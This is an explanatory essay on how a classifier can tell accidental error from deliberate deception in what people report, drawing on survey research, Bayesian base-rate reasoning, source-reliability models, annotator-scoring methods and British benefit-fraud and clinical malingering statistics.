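# Noise or Deception: How a Classifier Should Treat Misleading Input from Users

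## Input that is wrong by accident and input that is wrong on purpose

Many decisions depend on what people say about themselves. A benefits office calculates a payment from the income a claimant reports, and an AI assistant answers according to what its user says the request is for. Some of this input is wrong by accident, because people mistype, misread the question, or don't pay attention. Some is wrong on purpose, because they want the receiver to believe something false. Whoever acts on the input needs a *classifier*, which is any rule for sorting it, whether a person or a machine applies the rule. Sorting is hard because a mistake and a lie can look the same.

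In an American telephone survey, an interviewer asked a respondent how many people lived in the home and recorded the answer as five. About a week later, another interviewer asked the same respondent and recorded four. A classifier that holds both answers has found a *discrepancy*, a conflict between an input and another answer or record. If a payment depended on household size, someone might well suspect fraud, but the transcripts in Conrad and Schober's *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (2000) show that the respondent was sincere both times. In the first conversation, the respondent mentioned a sister at college who came home for the summer, and the interviewer, whose instructions forbade explaining the question, wrote down five. In the second, the interviewer explained that people away at school do not count.

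Conrad and Schober asked 227 people the same ten factual questions twice, on subjects such as their bedrooms and furniture. When the second interviewer only read the questions out again, 11.0% of the answers changed. When the second interviewer could explain what the questions meant, 21.8% changed. Conrad and Schober attributed the first figure to ordinary lapses of memory and reporting, and the difference between the two figures to the explanations. This suggests that people often contradict themselves even when they have no evident reason to lie.

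### Kinds of wrong input

*Noise* is error in an input that does not come from a wish to mislead. Some of it, such as a slip of the hand or a guess, is *random noise*, which has no pattern. Researchers for the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a very large American survey, asked the same people in 2010 and 2012 whether they were citizens. Of those who said yes in 2010, 20 people (0.1%) said no in 2012. Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner, in *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, treat them as people who made a mistake on the form. Errors this rare can still make up a large share of a small group. Only 105 people in the panel gave the non-citizen answer in 2012, so nearly a fifth of them had contradicted their 2010 answer.

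An *honest misunderstanding* is a sincere error that recurs in the same direction because the person has misread the question or holds a false belief. Repeating the question does not correct it. Conrad and Schober's respondents listed the purchases behind their answers, and in the first interview 57% of those purchases fitted the official definitions. The figure was still 57% after the questions were simply repeated, but 95% after they were explained. Many people, for instance, had counted petrol and meals as "moving expenses" when the survey's designers meant the fees of professional movers. People also misunderstand questions that use familiar words. *When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* reports that in 131 interviews about tobacco, 12% of respondents changed their answer on whether they had ever smoked 100 cigarettes after they were given a standard definition.

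*Carelessness* means answering without attending to the content of the question. *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (Bowling, Huang and DeSimone, 2025) describes people who answer while distracted or in a hurry, and others who skim or ignore the questions. Psychologists have sometimes called this "random responding", but *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting* (Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs, 2021) calls that term misleading. A bored respondent may tick 1-2-3-4-5 down the page, and people cannot produce truly random sequences even when they try.

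Careless answers can resemble opinions. In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) gave 1,112 Turkish students a questionnaire and hid an item in it that told them to choose "Neutral". The 126 who chose something else also answered the real items differently from the other students, in a way that fits a habit of agreeing with any statement. A person may also be careless on purpose, by deciding not to read the questions, but the answers still count as noise if the person doesn't want to create a false impression.

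*Ambiguous input* fits two or more meanings or explanations about equally well. Conrad and Schober imagine a baby-sitter, asked "did you have more than one job?", who wonders whether working for several families counts as one job or several. (Officially it counts as one.) If she just answers "yes", she could mean two occupations or two families. The organisers of Dogslife, an online study of pet dogs, asked owners "Does anybody in the household smoke?" and later visited some of the homes. Of the seven households where they found smoking, four had registered as non-smoking. When prompted, these owners said they only smoked outside. *Validity of Internet-Based Longitudinal Study Data* gives the likely explanation that they had taken "in the household" to mean "inside the house". Until the owners were prompted, their recorded "no" could equally well have been based on that reading or been a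 false denial.

*Deception* is input that a person gives to make the receiver believe something the person thinks is false. A claimant who lives with a partner but reports living alone to get a higher payment is deceiving the office. A patient who invents symptoms to retire early, which psychologists call malingering, is also deceiving. Teenagers who fill in surveys for a laugh are harder to classify. In one survey, 253 students said they used an artificial limb, and 99% of them were joking, according to the Florida public radio station WLRN. Joke answers are useless whatever the motive, but they are deception only if the student hopes the researcher will believe them.

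### Truth, intent and reliability

Checking an input against the facts cannot settle whether it is deceptive, because deception depends on what the sender is trying to do. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This definition does not require a false statement. In one of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and she replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her reply is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a true but misleading statement a palter.

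The opposite case comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tells his interrogators that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he believes the man is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be in the cemetery. On the traditional account, Ibbieta has lied even though his statement is true.

In security screening, examiners ask employees questions such as whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorized person, and the employees may not know what would count. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) points out that people may then believe they are lying when their answers are factually true, or believe they are telling the truth when their answers are false.

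Strictly, a person has deceived someone only if that someone ends up with a false belief. A classifier usually has to judge an input before the receiver has acted on it or even believed it, so a definition based on the attempt suits it better. On that definition, Mary and Ibbieta are both deceivers. It also matters little that a machine may be taking the answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that nobody can lie to something they believe to be a non-person, such as a robot, but it allows that people can lie to other people through a machine, for example by entering false answers at a bank's cash dispenser.

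A classifier therefore faces two questions that people often confuse: whether it can rely on the input, and whether the person is trying to mislead. The careless student gave worthless answers without meaning to mislead anyone, and Ibbieta gave good information while trying to mislead. So unreliable input is some reason to ask whether the person is trying to mislead, but it doesn't show that they are. Often the task only requires judging reliability, as when a researcher drops a careless respondent's answers from the data without accusing anyone.

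British benefit statistics, in principle, separate whether a payment was wrong from why it was wrong. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) reviews a sample of claims to see whether each claimant received the right amount. The definitions in the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) then divide the overpayments by cause. When a claimant gave inaccurate or incomplete information, the case is fraud if there is a suspicion of fraudulent intent, and claimant error if the department believes there was no such intent. The false information may be identical in the two cases. Overpayments caused by the authorities' own actions, delays or mistakes are classed as official error. This category shows that when an input conflicts with a record, the record may be wrong. The fraud category requires only suspicion, and the department's statisticians warn in DWP's *Background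 information and methodology note* that their estimates are "not a measure of proven fraud".

### From a contradiction to a probability

How strongly should a contradiction count as evidence of deception? Suppose a service has 10,000 users, of whom 100 deceive it. The *base rate* of deception, the share of deceivers among all users before anyone examines an individual case, is 1%. Suppose also that 80% of deceivers contradict an earlier answer, and that 5% of other users do the same for innocent reasons. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

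A rule that flags every contradiction will catch 80 of the deceivers, but it will also flag 5% of the other 9,900 users, which is 495 people. Deceivers therefore make up about 14% of the 575 flagged users. If the service classes every flagged user as a deceiver, the 495 who did not deceive are *false positives*.

Bayes' rule gives the same result more compactly when one writes it in odds:

**odds of deception after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio**

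The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Here it is 80% divided by 5%, or 16. Before the evidence, the odds of deception are 100 deceivers to 9,900 others, or 1 to 99, which is the base rate expressed as odds. Multiplying these odds by the likelihood ratio gives 16 to 99. The corresponding probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, which is 16/115, or 13.9%. This is the *posterior probability* of deception, its probability after combining the evidence with the base rate.

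The contradiction is fairly strong evidence of deception. It multiplies the odds by 16, but because they start at 1 to 99, the probability rises only from 1% to 14%. Consistency is evidence against deception. Deceivers stay consistent 20% of the time and other users 95% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 0.21, which lowers the probability for an unflagged user to roughly 0.2%. If the base rate changes, the probability that a flagged user is deceptive can change greatly, even if deceivers and honest users behave exactly as before.

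| Base rate of deception | Deceivers flagged | Others flagged | Deceivers as a share of all flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (10 in 10,000) | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% (100 in 10,000) | 80 | 495 | 13.9% |
| 20% (2,000 in 10,000) | 1,600 | 400 | 80% |

With a likelihood ratio of 16, a flagged user is more likely than not to be a deceiver only if the prior odds of deception are above 1 to 16, a base rate of just under 6%. Whether deceivers are that common in any real population has to be measured.

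The *base-rate fallacy* is to ignore this starting point and judge by the individual evidence alone. People often commit it by confusing two probabilities. They learn that 80% of deceivers contradict themselves and conclude that a person who contradicts himself is 80% likely to be a deceiver. In the population where 1% of people are deceivers, the probability is only 14%. Professionals who use tests every day make this mistake too. Researchers told physicians that 1% of a group of patients had a malignancy, that a test detected 80% of malignancies, and that it gave a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients. About 95 in 100 physicians put the chance of malignancy after a positive result at around 75%. The correct answer is about 7.5%.

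The same arithmetic applies to lie detection, where more is at stake. The National Research Council's committee imagined testing 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, with a test more accurate than it thought polygraphs could be. If the threshold is set to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. A more lenient threshold reduces that number to 39 but lets eight of the ten spies pass. The committee also compared two groups taking a less accurate test. A person who fails has an 81% chance of being deceptive among criminal suspects, half of whom are guilty, but only a 0.4% chance among employees, one in a thousand of whom is deceptive. The likelihood ratio is a little over 4 in both groups. The committee found that the base rate mattered far more than the test's accuracy or the choice of threshold. The test alone cannot show which of the people who failed are guilty.

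The 5% in the likelihood ratio is a single rate for everyone who contradicts himself innocently, and it may be much too low. Conrad and Schober cite repeat interviews in the American government's labour-force survey in which 3.7% of respondents changed their answer about working full time, while 33.7% changed their answer about being unemployed. With 33.7% in place of 5% and a base rate of 1%, the likelihood ratio drops from 16 to about 2.4, and only 2.3% of flagged users are deceivers. The two kinds of contradiction would look alike in a log of discrepancies, but one about unemployment would be far weaker evidence of deception than one about full-time work.

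## What each explanation predicts

A likelihood ratio compares how often deceivers would produce an input with how often everyone else would. Calling an input "odd" doesn't give either probability, because it means only that an accurate, attentive person would rarely produce that input. An odd input could come from a slip of the hand, a misunderstanding or a lie.

Suppose a benefit claimant's online form gives a date of birth of 1 January 1900. Hardly anything could look stranger, yet the strangeness counts against deception. Someone who leaves a drop-down menu on its first entry will produce that date, while someone who wants to mislead the office about her age will pick a date it might believe. If one careless claimant in 100 leaves the menu untouched and only one deceiver in 10,000 does, the date favours carelessness by 100 to 1. Another claimant reports savings just under the limit at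 which payments stop, which looks quite ordinary. But if 2% of honest claimants have savings in that narrow range, and 20% of people who lie about their savings choose a figure in it, the report multiplies the odds of deception by ten. (All these figures are invented.)

Before an input can support an explanation, someone has to turn the explanation into a *model*, a rule that gives every possible input a probability. Those probabilities must add up to one. A vague explanation such as "He's up to something" fits a high figure, a low figure and a blank space equally well, so its model has to divide the probability among all of them, and observing any one of them adds little support.

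### Sources that may be guessing

Philosophers who study testimony have built models of this kind for a receiver who doesn't know how far to trust a source. In the model that Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published in 2003, a reliable source always reports the truth, and an unreliable source answers at random. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out the formulas. Let p be the probability that the receiver gives a claim beforehand, t the probability that the source is reliable, and a the probability that an unreliable source affirms the claim, which is one half if it is in effect tossing a coin. When the source affirms the claim, Bayes' rule gives:

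**probability that the claim is true = p[t + (1 − t)a] / [pt + (1 − t)a]**

**probability that the source is reliable = pt / [pt + (1 − t)a]**

The denominator of both fractions is the total probability that the source affirms the claim. Suppose the receiver thinks a claim 30% likely and the source 70% likely to be reliable. After the source affirms the claim, its probability rises to 71%, and the probability that the source is reliable falls to 58%. Trust in the source falls whenever p is lower than a, because a guesser is then more likely than a reliable source to affirm the claim. In this model, an implausible statement counts against the person who makes it only in this sense.

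The loss of trust need not last. If a second, independent source with the same 70% chance of being reliable also affirms the claim, the claim's probability rises to 93% and trust in the first source recovers to 77%, above where it began. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found this fall and recovery in people's ratings of sources. The ratings dropped again when participants learned that the sources shared a background, as the model predicts. A classifier that lowers its trust in a user after an unlikely statement should therefore be able to raise it again later.

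The model's assumption that a reliable source never errs is much too strict for people who contradict themselves. It implies that anyone who answers both "yes" and "no" to the same question is guessing, and that the receiver should ignore both answers. By that standard, Conrad and Schober's respondent who reported a household of five and then of four was guessing. A realistic model of an honest source has to give honest errors some probability.

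### Sources that are wrong more often than right

Bovens and Hartmann's basic model also has no place for a systematic liar, since the worst a source can do is guess. Erik Olsson's model of 2011 does have one. It uses *source reliability* in the sense of the probability, r, that a report is correct. On a yes-or-no question, r can run from 1 (always right) through one half (guessing) down to 0 (always wrong). If the source is equally accurate whether the claim is true or false, it affirms a true claim with probability r and a false one with probability 1 − r. The likelihood ratio is one divided by the other:

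**odds after the source affirms the claim = odds before × r/(1 − r)**

A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9. A guesser leaves the odds unchanged, and a source that is right 10% of the time divides them by 9. A receiver who knows this can reverse that last source's answers and be right 90% of the time. By the same reasoning, a source that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. Psychologists apply a version of this reasoning when someone scores below chance on a test.

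The receiver has to know which kind of source it has. If r is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, the average is 50%, and a single report gives the receiver no information. The source also has to stay predictable, because a liar who notices that the receiver is reversing his answers can start telling the truth. Reversal works fully only when there are two possible answers. With four, a report from a source that is always wrong rules out only one.

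Olsson's receiver is unsure of r and so spreads probability over all its possible values. The average of that spread, m, takes the place of r in the formula above, and each report that affirms the claim also changes the spread:

**new weight on reliability x = old weight × [xp + (1 − x)(1 − p)] / [mp + (1 − m)(1 − p)]**

The numerator is the probability that a source of reliability x would affirm the claim, and the denominator is the average of that probability over all values of x. So trust rises when a report agrees with what the receiver already believes and falls when it doesn't.

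This is a dangerous way to judge a source. Suppose a receiver thinks a claim is 50% likely and starts with an average trust of two thirds, using the starting spread that Merdes and colleagues chose. The claim is false, and a liar affirms it three times. If the receiver applies the formulas to one report at a time, belief in the falsehood rises to 67%, then 80%, then 90%, and trust in the liar rises to 75%. The first lie raises the receiver's belief in the claim, so the next lie looks like confirmation. Merdes and colleagues point out that the correct Bayesian procedure considers all the reports together. That procedure gives a belief of 80% after three lies, which is less extreme but still badly wrong.

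Merdes and colleagues tested the models in a simulation in which a receiver received ten reports from one source. They varied the source's true reliability and the base rate of true claims from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. They compared Olsson's rule, a version of Bovens and Hartmann's rule that handles one report at a time, and a rule that kept trust fixed at about two thirds. When the receivers had no initial information about the base rate, the three rules ended up about equally accurate. None worked well for sources that were usually wrong, even though Olsson's rule can represent such sources.

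Giving the receivers the true base rate as their starting belief helped Olsson's rule recognise these sources, mainly where the base rate was extreme, but the gain in accuracy was limited. With reliable sources and extreme base rates, Olsson's rule did worse than fixed trust, because the starting belief was so strong that the reports had almost no effect. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model can work out a source's reliability without some record of whether its past reports were true. For a classifier, this means that comparing a user's statements with its own expectations is a poor substitute for checking some of them.

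People seem quite ready to treat a source as worse than a guesser even without any such record. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 99 people to rate from 0 to 10 how convincing they found claims such as "valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough". The participants rated each claim again after learning who had made it. Ratings rose by about 1.8 points when the source was someone like a clinical nurse specialist and fell by about 0.7 when it was someone like a drug addict. In a repeat with 79 people recruited online, the fall was about 1.7. A guesser's report should have left the ratings unchanged. Collins and colleagues take the fall as support for Olsson's model, and it probably does support the model as a description of what people do. But being told that a man is a drug addict is not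 evidence that he is wrong about coughs more than half the time.

### Three kinds of source, and a fourth

Now suppose the receiver can check the reports. A source may be accurate (wrong 10% of the time), random (wrong 50% of the time) or inverting (wrong 90% of the time), and the receiver starts with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three. If the first report is wrong, the receiver multiplies each starting probability by that type's error rate, which gives 0.07, 0.10 and 0.09. Dividing each of these by their total, 0.26, gives new probabilities of about 0.27, 0.38 and 0.35. If the second report is also wrong, the receiver repeats the calculation, starting from the new probabilities.

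| Kind of source | At the start | After one wrong report | After two wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70% | 27% | 5% |
| Random | 20% | 38% | 36% |
| Inverting | 10% | 35% | 59% |

After one error, the receiver can't tell what is wrong with the source. The chance that its next report is correct is 47%, so that report would be almost useless as evidence. After two errors the chance is 29%, and the receiver should treat the next report as mild evidence for the opposite of what it states.

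The 59% is the probability that the source is inverting, not that it is lying. "Inverting" describes a record of answers, and honest people can produce the same record as liars. For example, someone who reads a rating scale backwards will sincerely report satisfaction as dissatisfaction. Suppose the 10% for inverting sources consists of 8% for people with this kind of misunderstanding and 2% for deceivers, and both groups are wrong nine times out of ten. After two wrong reports, the 59% divides into 47% for misunderstanding and 12% for deception.

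Further wrong reports don't help the receiver distinguish misunderstanding from deception, because the two explanations give every wrong report the same probability. The likelihood ratio between them is 1, so misunderstanding remains four times as likely as deception. After ten wrong reports in a row, the receiver can be over 99% sure that the source is inverting and still only about 20% sure that it is deceiving. The four-to-one ratio came from the starting probabilities. To change it, the receiver needs evidence that the two explanations predict differently, such as whether the answers improve after someone explains the question.

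Honest misunderstanding also makes the table's calculation wrong, because the table assumes that the two errors are independent and so gives an accurate source only a 1 in 100 chance of making both. If both reports answer the same question, and the person got it wrong the first time because she misread it, she will very likely get it wrong again, as Conrad and Schober's respondents did. If an accurate source always repeats its first error, while the other two kinds behave as before, the probabilities after two wrong reports are 35% for accurate, 25% for random and 40% for inverting. That 35% is seven times the figure in the table. A classifier that counts a repeated answer as a second independent error can mistake an honest person for a liar just because it asked the same unclear question again.

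### Knowledge and helpfulness

A single figure for reliability also combines whether the source knows the answer with whether it wants the receiver to know it, and these can vary separately. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a carpenter who knows a great deal about wood but recommends the wrong kind because she has a surplus to sell. Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, modelled how young children might judge a source's knowledge and intent at once while also learning what things are called.

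In the model, an informant gives an object a label, ℓ. The child infers the correct label, s, along with whether the informant is knowledgeable, k, and helpful, h:

**P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) × P(s) × P(k) × P(h)**

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". One works out the right-hand side for every combination of s, k and h and divides each result by the total. The first term on the right depends on what the informant believes, b, which the child cannot see and so has to average over:

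**P(ℓ | s, k, h) = the sum, over every possible belief b, of P(ℓ | b, h) × P(b | k, s)**

A knowledgeable informant believes the correct label, and an ignorant one believes a random label. A helpful informant tends to choose the label most likely to make the child share the informant's belief, while an unhelpful one tends to avoid that label. A child who already knows what the object is called learns only about the person from the label, while a child who already knows the person well learns mostly about the object.

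Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four published experiments. In one, a puppet looked under two cups to see which one hid a piece of candy, and the experimenter warned the children that the puppet always told lies. Four-year-olds then chose the cup the puppet had *not* pointed to about 77% of the time, while three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet. The model fitted the four-year-olds' choices across the experiments fairly well (a correlation of 0.82) with a mild prior expectation of 0.6 that people are helpful. Fitting the three-year-olds' choices required a stronger prior of 0.9. Shafto and colleagues accept that the younger children may just not have understood the word "liar". A later study by Eaves and Shafto covered a wider range of ages and again found that reasoning about intent develops while reasoning about knowledge hardly changes.

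The model has a serious gap when used to separate deception from error. It assumes that ignorant informants are wrong at random, so it leaves out people who are honest but consistently wrong. With two possible answers, an ignorant informant is wrong half the time. If a liar who knows the truth always gives the wrong answer, each error doubles the odds of lying over ignorance, and three errors multiply them by eight. The model would therefore classify an informant who sincerely confuses left with right as a knowing liar.

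The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of possible answers. With four labels, an ignorant informant is wrong 75% of the time, so three errors multiply the odds of lying by only about 2.4. Wrong answers to an open question are therefore weaker evidence of lying than the same number of wrong answers to a yes-or-no question.

### Scoring annotators without an answer key

Organisations that pay people online to label pictures and texts have to judge the accuracy of thousands of labellers, usually without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed the standard method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They designed it for medical records, to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the patient's true state. The method can start from the majority answer on each item and estimate how often each observer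 departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the observers who seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

*Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Raykar and Yu, 2012) describes each annotator by α, the probability of answering "yes" when the truth is yes, and β, the probability of answering "no" when the truth is no. A "yes" multiplies the odds by α/(1 − β), which is the earlier r/(1 − r) when α = β. An annotator who labels at random answers "yes" equally often whatever the truth, so α equals 1 − β and the labels carry no information. The paper calls such a person a spammer and scores annotators by (α + β − 1)², which is 0 for a spammer and 1 for someone who is always right.

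This score can differ sharply from accuracy. If the correct label is "no" for 95% of the items, an annotator who answers "no" to everything is right 95% of the time but scores zero. An annotator who is right only 10% of the time on both kinds of item scores 0.64, the same as one who is right 90% of the time on both, because the method can reverse the labels.

In one of Raykar and Yu's tests, 39 people sorted 108 photographs of birds into Indigo Buntings and Blue Grosbeaks. Majority voting got 76% of the photographs right. Dawid and Skene's approach, which keeps everyone but gives their answers different weights, got 90%. Raykar and Yu's own procedure discarded 11 people as spammers and got 91%. Nearly all of the improvement over majority voting came from estimating how each person errs.

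Raykar and Yu use the word "malicious" for annotators whose α and β add up to less than 1. The calculation uses only labels, so someone who had learned the names of the two birds the wrong way round would fall into the same category as a saboteur. A score near zero is just as ambiguous. In another of their data sets, 33 volunteers classified Irish news articles as positive, negative or irrelevant. The organisers remembered that Annotator 7 had argued at length about what the question meant and had changed his approach at least once. He received a low rank, although he seems to have thought harder about the task than most people would.

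The method also depends on most annotators being right more often than wrong. If every true answer were reversed and each annotator's accuracy and error rates were swapped, the observed labels would be exactly as probable as before, so the labels alone cannot show whether the crowd is competent or everyone is inverting the answers. Starting from the majority vote means assuming that the crowd is competent. An employer can test that assumption by mixing in some items whose answers are known, a remedy that Merdes and colleagues' simulations also suggest.

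In Dawid and Skene's model, each annotator's error rates do not vary with an item's difficulty. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds terms for how difficult an item is and how easily people can guess its label. Without such terms, an annotator who happened to receive the hardest items could look careless, or even malicious, for making mistakes anyone would have made.

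## How common deception is

Every person belongs to many populations, each with its own base rate. Suppose a British claimant on Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income, has reported the wrong income. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), fraud accounted for 2.2% of all benefit spending in 2025–26, but 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit and 0.0% of spending on the State Pension. The overall figure is 4.2% when the State Pension is excluded, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026).

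The best starting point is usually the rate of deception in the narrowest group that the office already knew the person belonged to, provided someone has measured it on enough cases. For this claimant, that group is people on Universal Credit. The department reviewed 3,998 Universal Credit claims for its estimate, which is enough for an overall rate, but a sample that size would include only a few people from a narrower group such as self-employed plumbers.

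The group used to estimate the starting rate of deception should not be defined by the suspicious evidence. If a claims office starts from the rate of fraud among claimants whose reported income conflicts with tax records, that rate already reflects the conflict. Multiplying by a likelihood ratio for the same conflict would count it twice.

Rates differ between groups partly because people differ in what they can gain and how likely they are to get away with it. The State Pension depends on age and contribution record, so a pensioner has little to misreport. Universal Credit depends on earnings, savings and whether the claimant lives with a partner, and the department relies heavily on claimants to report these. Failures to declare them account for more than £6 in every £10 of Universal Credit fraud. Rates also change over time. Fraud in Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit,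 rose from 0.4% to 1.4% of spending in one year.

### Shares of money and shares of people

The British figures for 2025–26 come from a random sample of 13,043 claims across six benefits. DWP staff compared records, interviewed claimants (mostly by telephone), and asked for evidence such as bank statements. Because the sample is random, it is a much better source for a base rate than DWP's fraud investigations, which often begin with a referral or a warning sign. For benefits it did not review that year, DWP used older rates or rates from similar benefits.

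Across all benefits, the department overpaid 3.2% of its spending: 2.2% through fraud, 0.6% through claimant error and 0.4% through official error. The 95% range for fraud is 2.0% to 2.4%. The rates for individual benefits differ widely.

| Benefit | Fraud, % of spending | Claimant error, % of spending | Official error, % of spending | Claims overpaid for any reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit | 6.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 21 in 100 |
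| Pension Credit | 3.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 33 in 100 |
| Housing Benefit | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 15 in 100 |
| Personal Independence Payment | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3 in 100 |
| State Pension | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 2 in 100 |

The percentages for fraud and error are shares of money, not of people. An office that pays 100 claimants £100 each loses 2% of its money if two of them are entitled to nothing, but also if 20 of them are each overpaid by £10. Pension Credit, which tops up the incomes of poorer pensioners, is closer to the second case. The department overpaid 10% of the money but a third of the claims, and more than half of those claims were overpaid by less than £10 a week. So 2.2% is the wrong number to use in Bayes' rule as the probability that a claimant is committing fraud.

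Once an office knows that a claimant gave wrong information, it needs to compare how common fraud and claimant error are. Fraud accounts for 89% of the money lost through these two causes on Universal Credit, but 43% on Pension Credit. An undeclared savings account would therefore suggest fraud more strongly on Universal Credit than on Pension Credit, even if both claimants had filled in their forms the same way. These percentages are shares of money, so if the typical fraud is larger than the typical mistake, fraud's share of the people involved will be lower.

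Surveys about everyday lying raise a similar problem, because the average number of lies per person doesn't show how many people lie. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (Ott, Cardie and Hancock, 2012) summarises a survey in which Americans reported an average of about 1.65 lies in the previous 24 hours. But 60% reported no lies at all, so the rest must have averaged about four each.

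### How officials decide that it was fraud

DWP counts an overpayment as fraud if it suspects intent and the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand how the information affected the payment. This is a lower standard than for a criminal conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The department assumes fraud when a claimant does not send the evidence that reviewers ask for. It stops the benefit and records the whole award as fraud. Four months later, its staff look for information that might explain the missing evidence. Tax records might show, for instance, that the claimant had started a full-time job and no longer needed the benefit.

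Until recently, people who came back to Universal Credit after losing it in this way had their payments restored without further checks, so the assumed fraud stayed in the statistics. The department now asks returning claimants for the missing evidence and removes the assumed fraud from the statistics if that evidence passes its checks. Applying this change to the 2024–25 figures cut Universal Credit fraud by £130 million, or roughly 2.5%, although claimants' behaviour had not changed. It is still unclear how many of the people who never came back were honest, since those with valid evidence were probably more likely to return.

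A change of this kind can look like a change in behaviour. The National Audit Office reports that Universal Credit fraud fell from 8.0% to 6.8% of spending, but it uses the uncorrected figure for the earlier year. The £130 million accounts for about 0.2 percentage points of that fall.

The department is more cautious about claimants who never take part in a review and leave no evidence of why. They made up 1.8% of the sampled cases. The department keeps a case in the figures if staff already suspected fraud, and removes it if the person soon reclaims at a similar rate. Most of these cases fit neither description, so the department calls them "inconclusive" and leaves them out of its headline estimate. The inconclusive cases represent £1.1 billion, and if all of them were fraudulent, fraud would rise from 2.2% to about 2.6% of spending.

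The order in which DWP counts fraud and error also affects its estimates. Suppose it overpaid a claimant by £50, and reviewers find both a fraud worth £50 and an official error worth £30. DWP cannot count £80, because it overpaid only £50. It counts fraud first, then claimant error, then official error, so this case adds £50 to fraud and nothing to official error. DWP acknowledges that its estimates may understate claimant error and official error as a result.

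Personal Independence Payment shows how much the definitions can matter. People receiving it must report an improvement in their condition, but many improve so gradually that they could not be expected to know when to report it. The Department for Work and Pensions leaves the resulting overpayments, worth £1,030 million, out of its headline figures. Those figures include £410 million of fraud and £210 million of claimant error, so fraud makes up two thirds of the money lost through claimants. Adding the excluded overpayments, which are honest errors, reduces fraud's share to a quarter.

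The department and the National Audit Office disagree about whether some errors are the claimant's or the department's. When claimants don't declare income from another benefit, the department sometimes calls this claimant error, although its own records show what it is paying them. The National Audit Office has argued since 2018–19 that these are official errors. The department overpaid an estimated £62 million in 2025–26 by failing to take such income into account.

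### Exaggerated symptoms

Insurers and employers in North America often send people who claim compensation to a clinician outside the claimant's usual medical team. In *Prevalence of symptom exaggeration among North American independent medical evaluation examinees*, Darzi, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined data on 46 groups of these claimants. The groups totaled 9,794 people, most of whom had brain injuries or chronic pain. Depending on the group, researchers classed 17% to 67% of people as exaggerating their symptoms, and the pooled estimate was 35%.

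The researchers could not establish the truth directly. Most used published criteria that require both a substantial external incentive, such as a compensation claim, and implausible test results or symptom reports. Many of the results came from validity tests, which are designed to show whether a person's answers can be trusted. Darzi and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had tested the reliability or validity of the criteria as a whole, and they rated the certainty of their estimate as low. They also warned against treating exaggeration as malingering, because malingering presumes intent. A frightened patient may overstate her pain without meaning to mislead anyone.

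Their conclusion that almost half of women may exaggerate goes too far. They base it on a higher rate of exaggeration in studies where at least 40% of the participants were women (47%, against 31% in the others). But they compared studies, not women with men, and the studies with more women may have differed in other ways. A clinician who used 47% as the base rate for a female patient would be using a rate that nobody had measured for women.

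Hospital records give far lower figures. Berlot, Pollak and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and demographic associations of recorded feigning in functional neurological disorder*, searched an international network of electronic records for patients whom clinicians had labelled as malingerers. They focused on functional neurological disorder, in which people have seizures, weakness or other symptoms that they experience as involuntary, although their bodies can still work normally. After this diagnosis, 1.36% of patients were recorded as malingering, compared with 0.42% after a diagnosis of recurrent depression and 0.17% after one of multiple sclerosis.

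The 35% and the roughly 1% come from groups with different incentives and illnesses, but they were also counted differently, so the gap doesn't mean that people at compensation examinations are 25 times as likely to lie. Researchers applied their criteria to everyone in a study, whereas a hospital record exists only if a clinician suspected malingering and was willing to write it down. Darzi and colleagues note that clinicians hesitate to do this because intent is hard to determine and patients may sue.

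Prejudice may also affect who gets labelled a malingerer. Berlot and colleagues found that, among patients with functional neurological disorder, malingering was recorded more often for Black patients and for people with a history of stigmatised conditions such as HIV. They regard this as a possible sign of bias. If they are right, a classifier that learned its base rates from these records would also learn the clinicians' prejudices.

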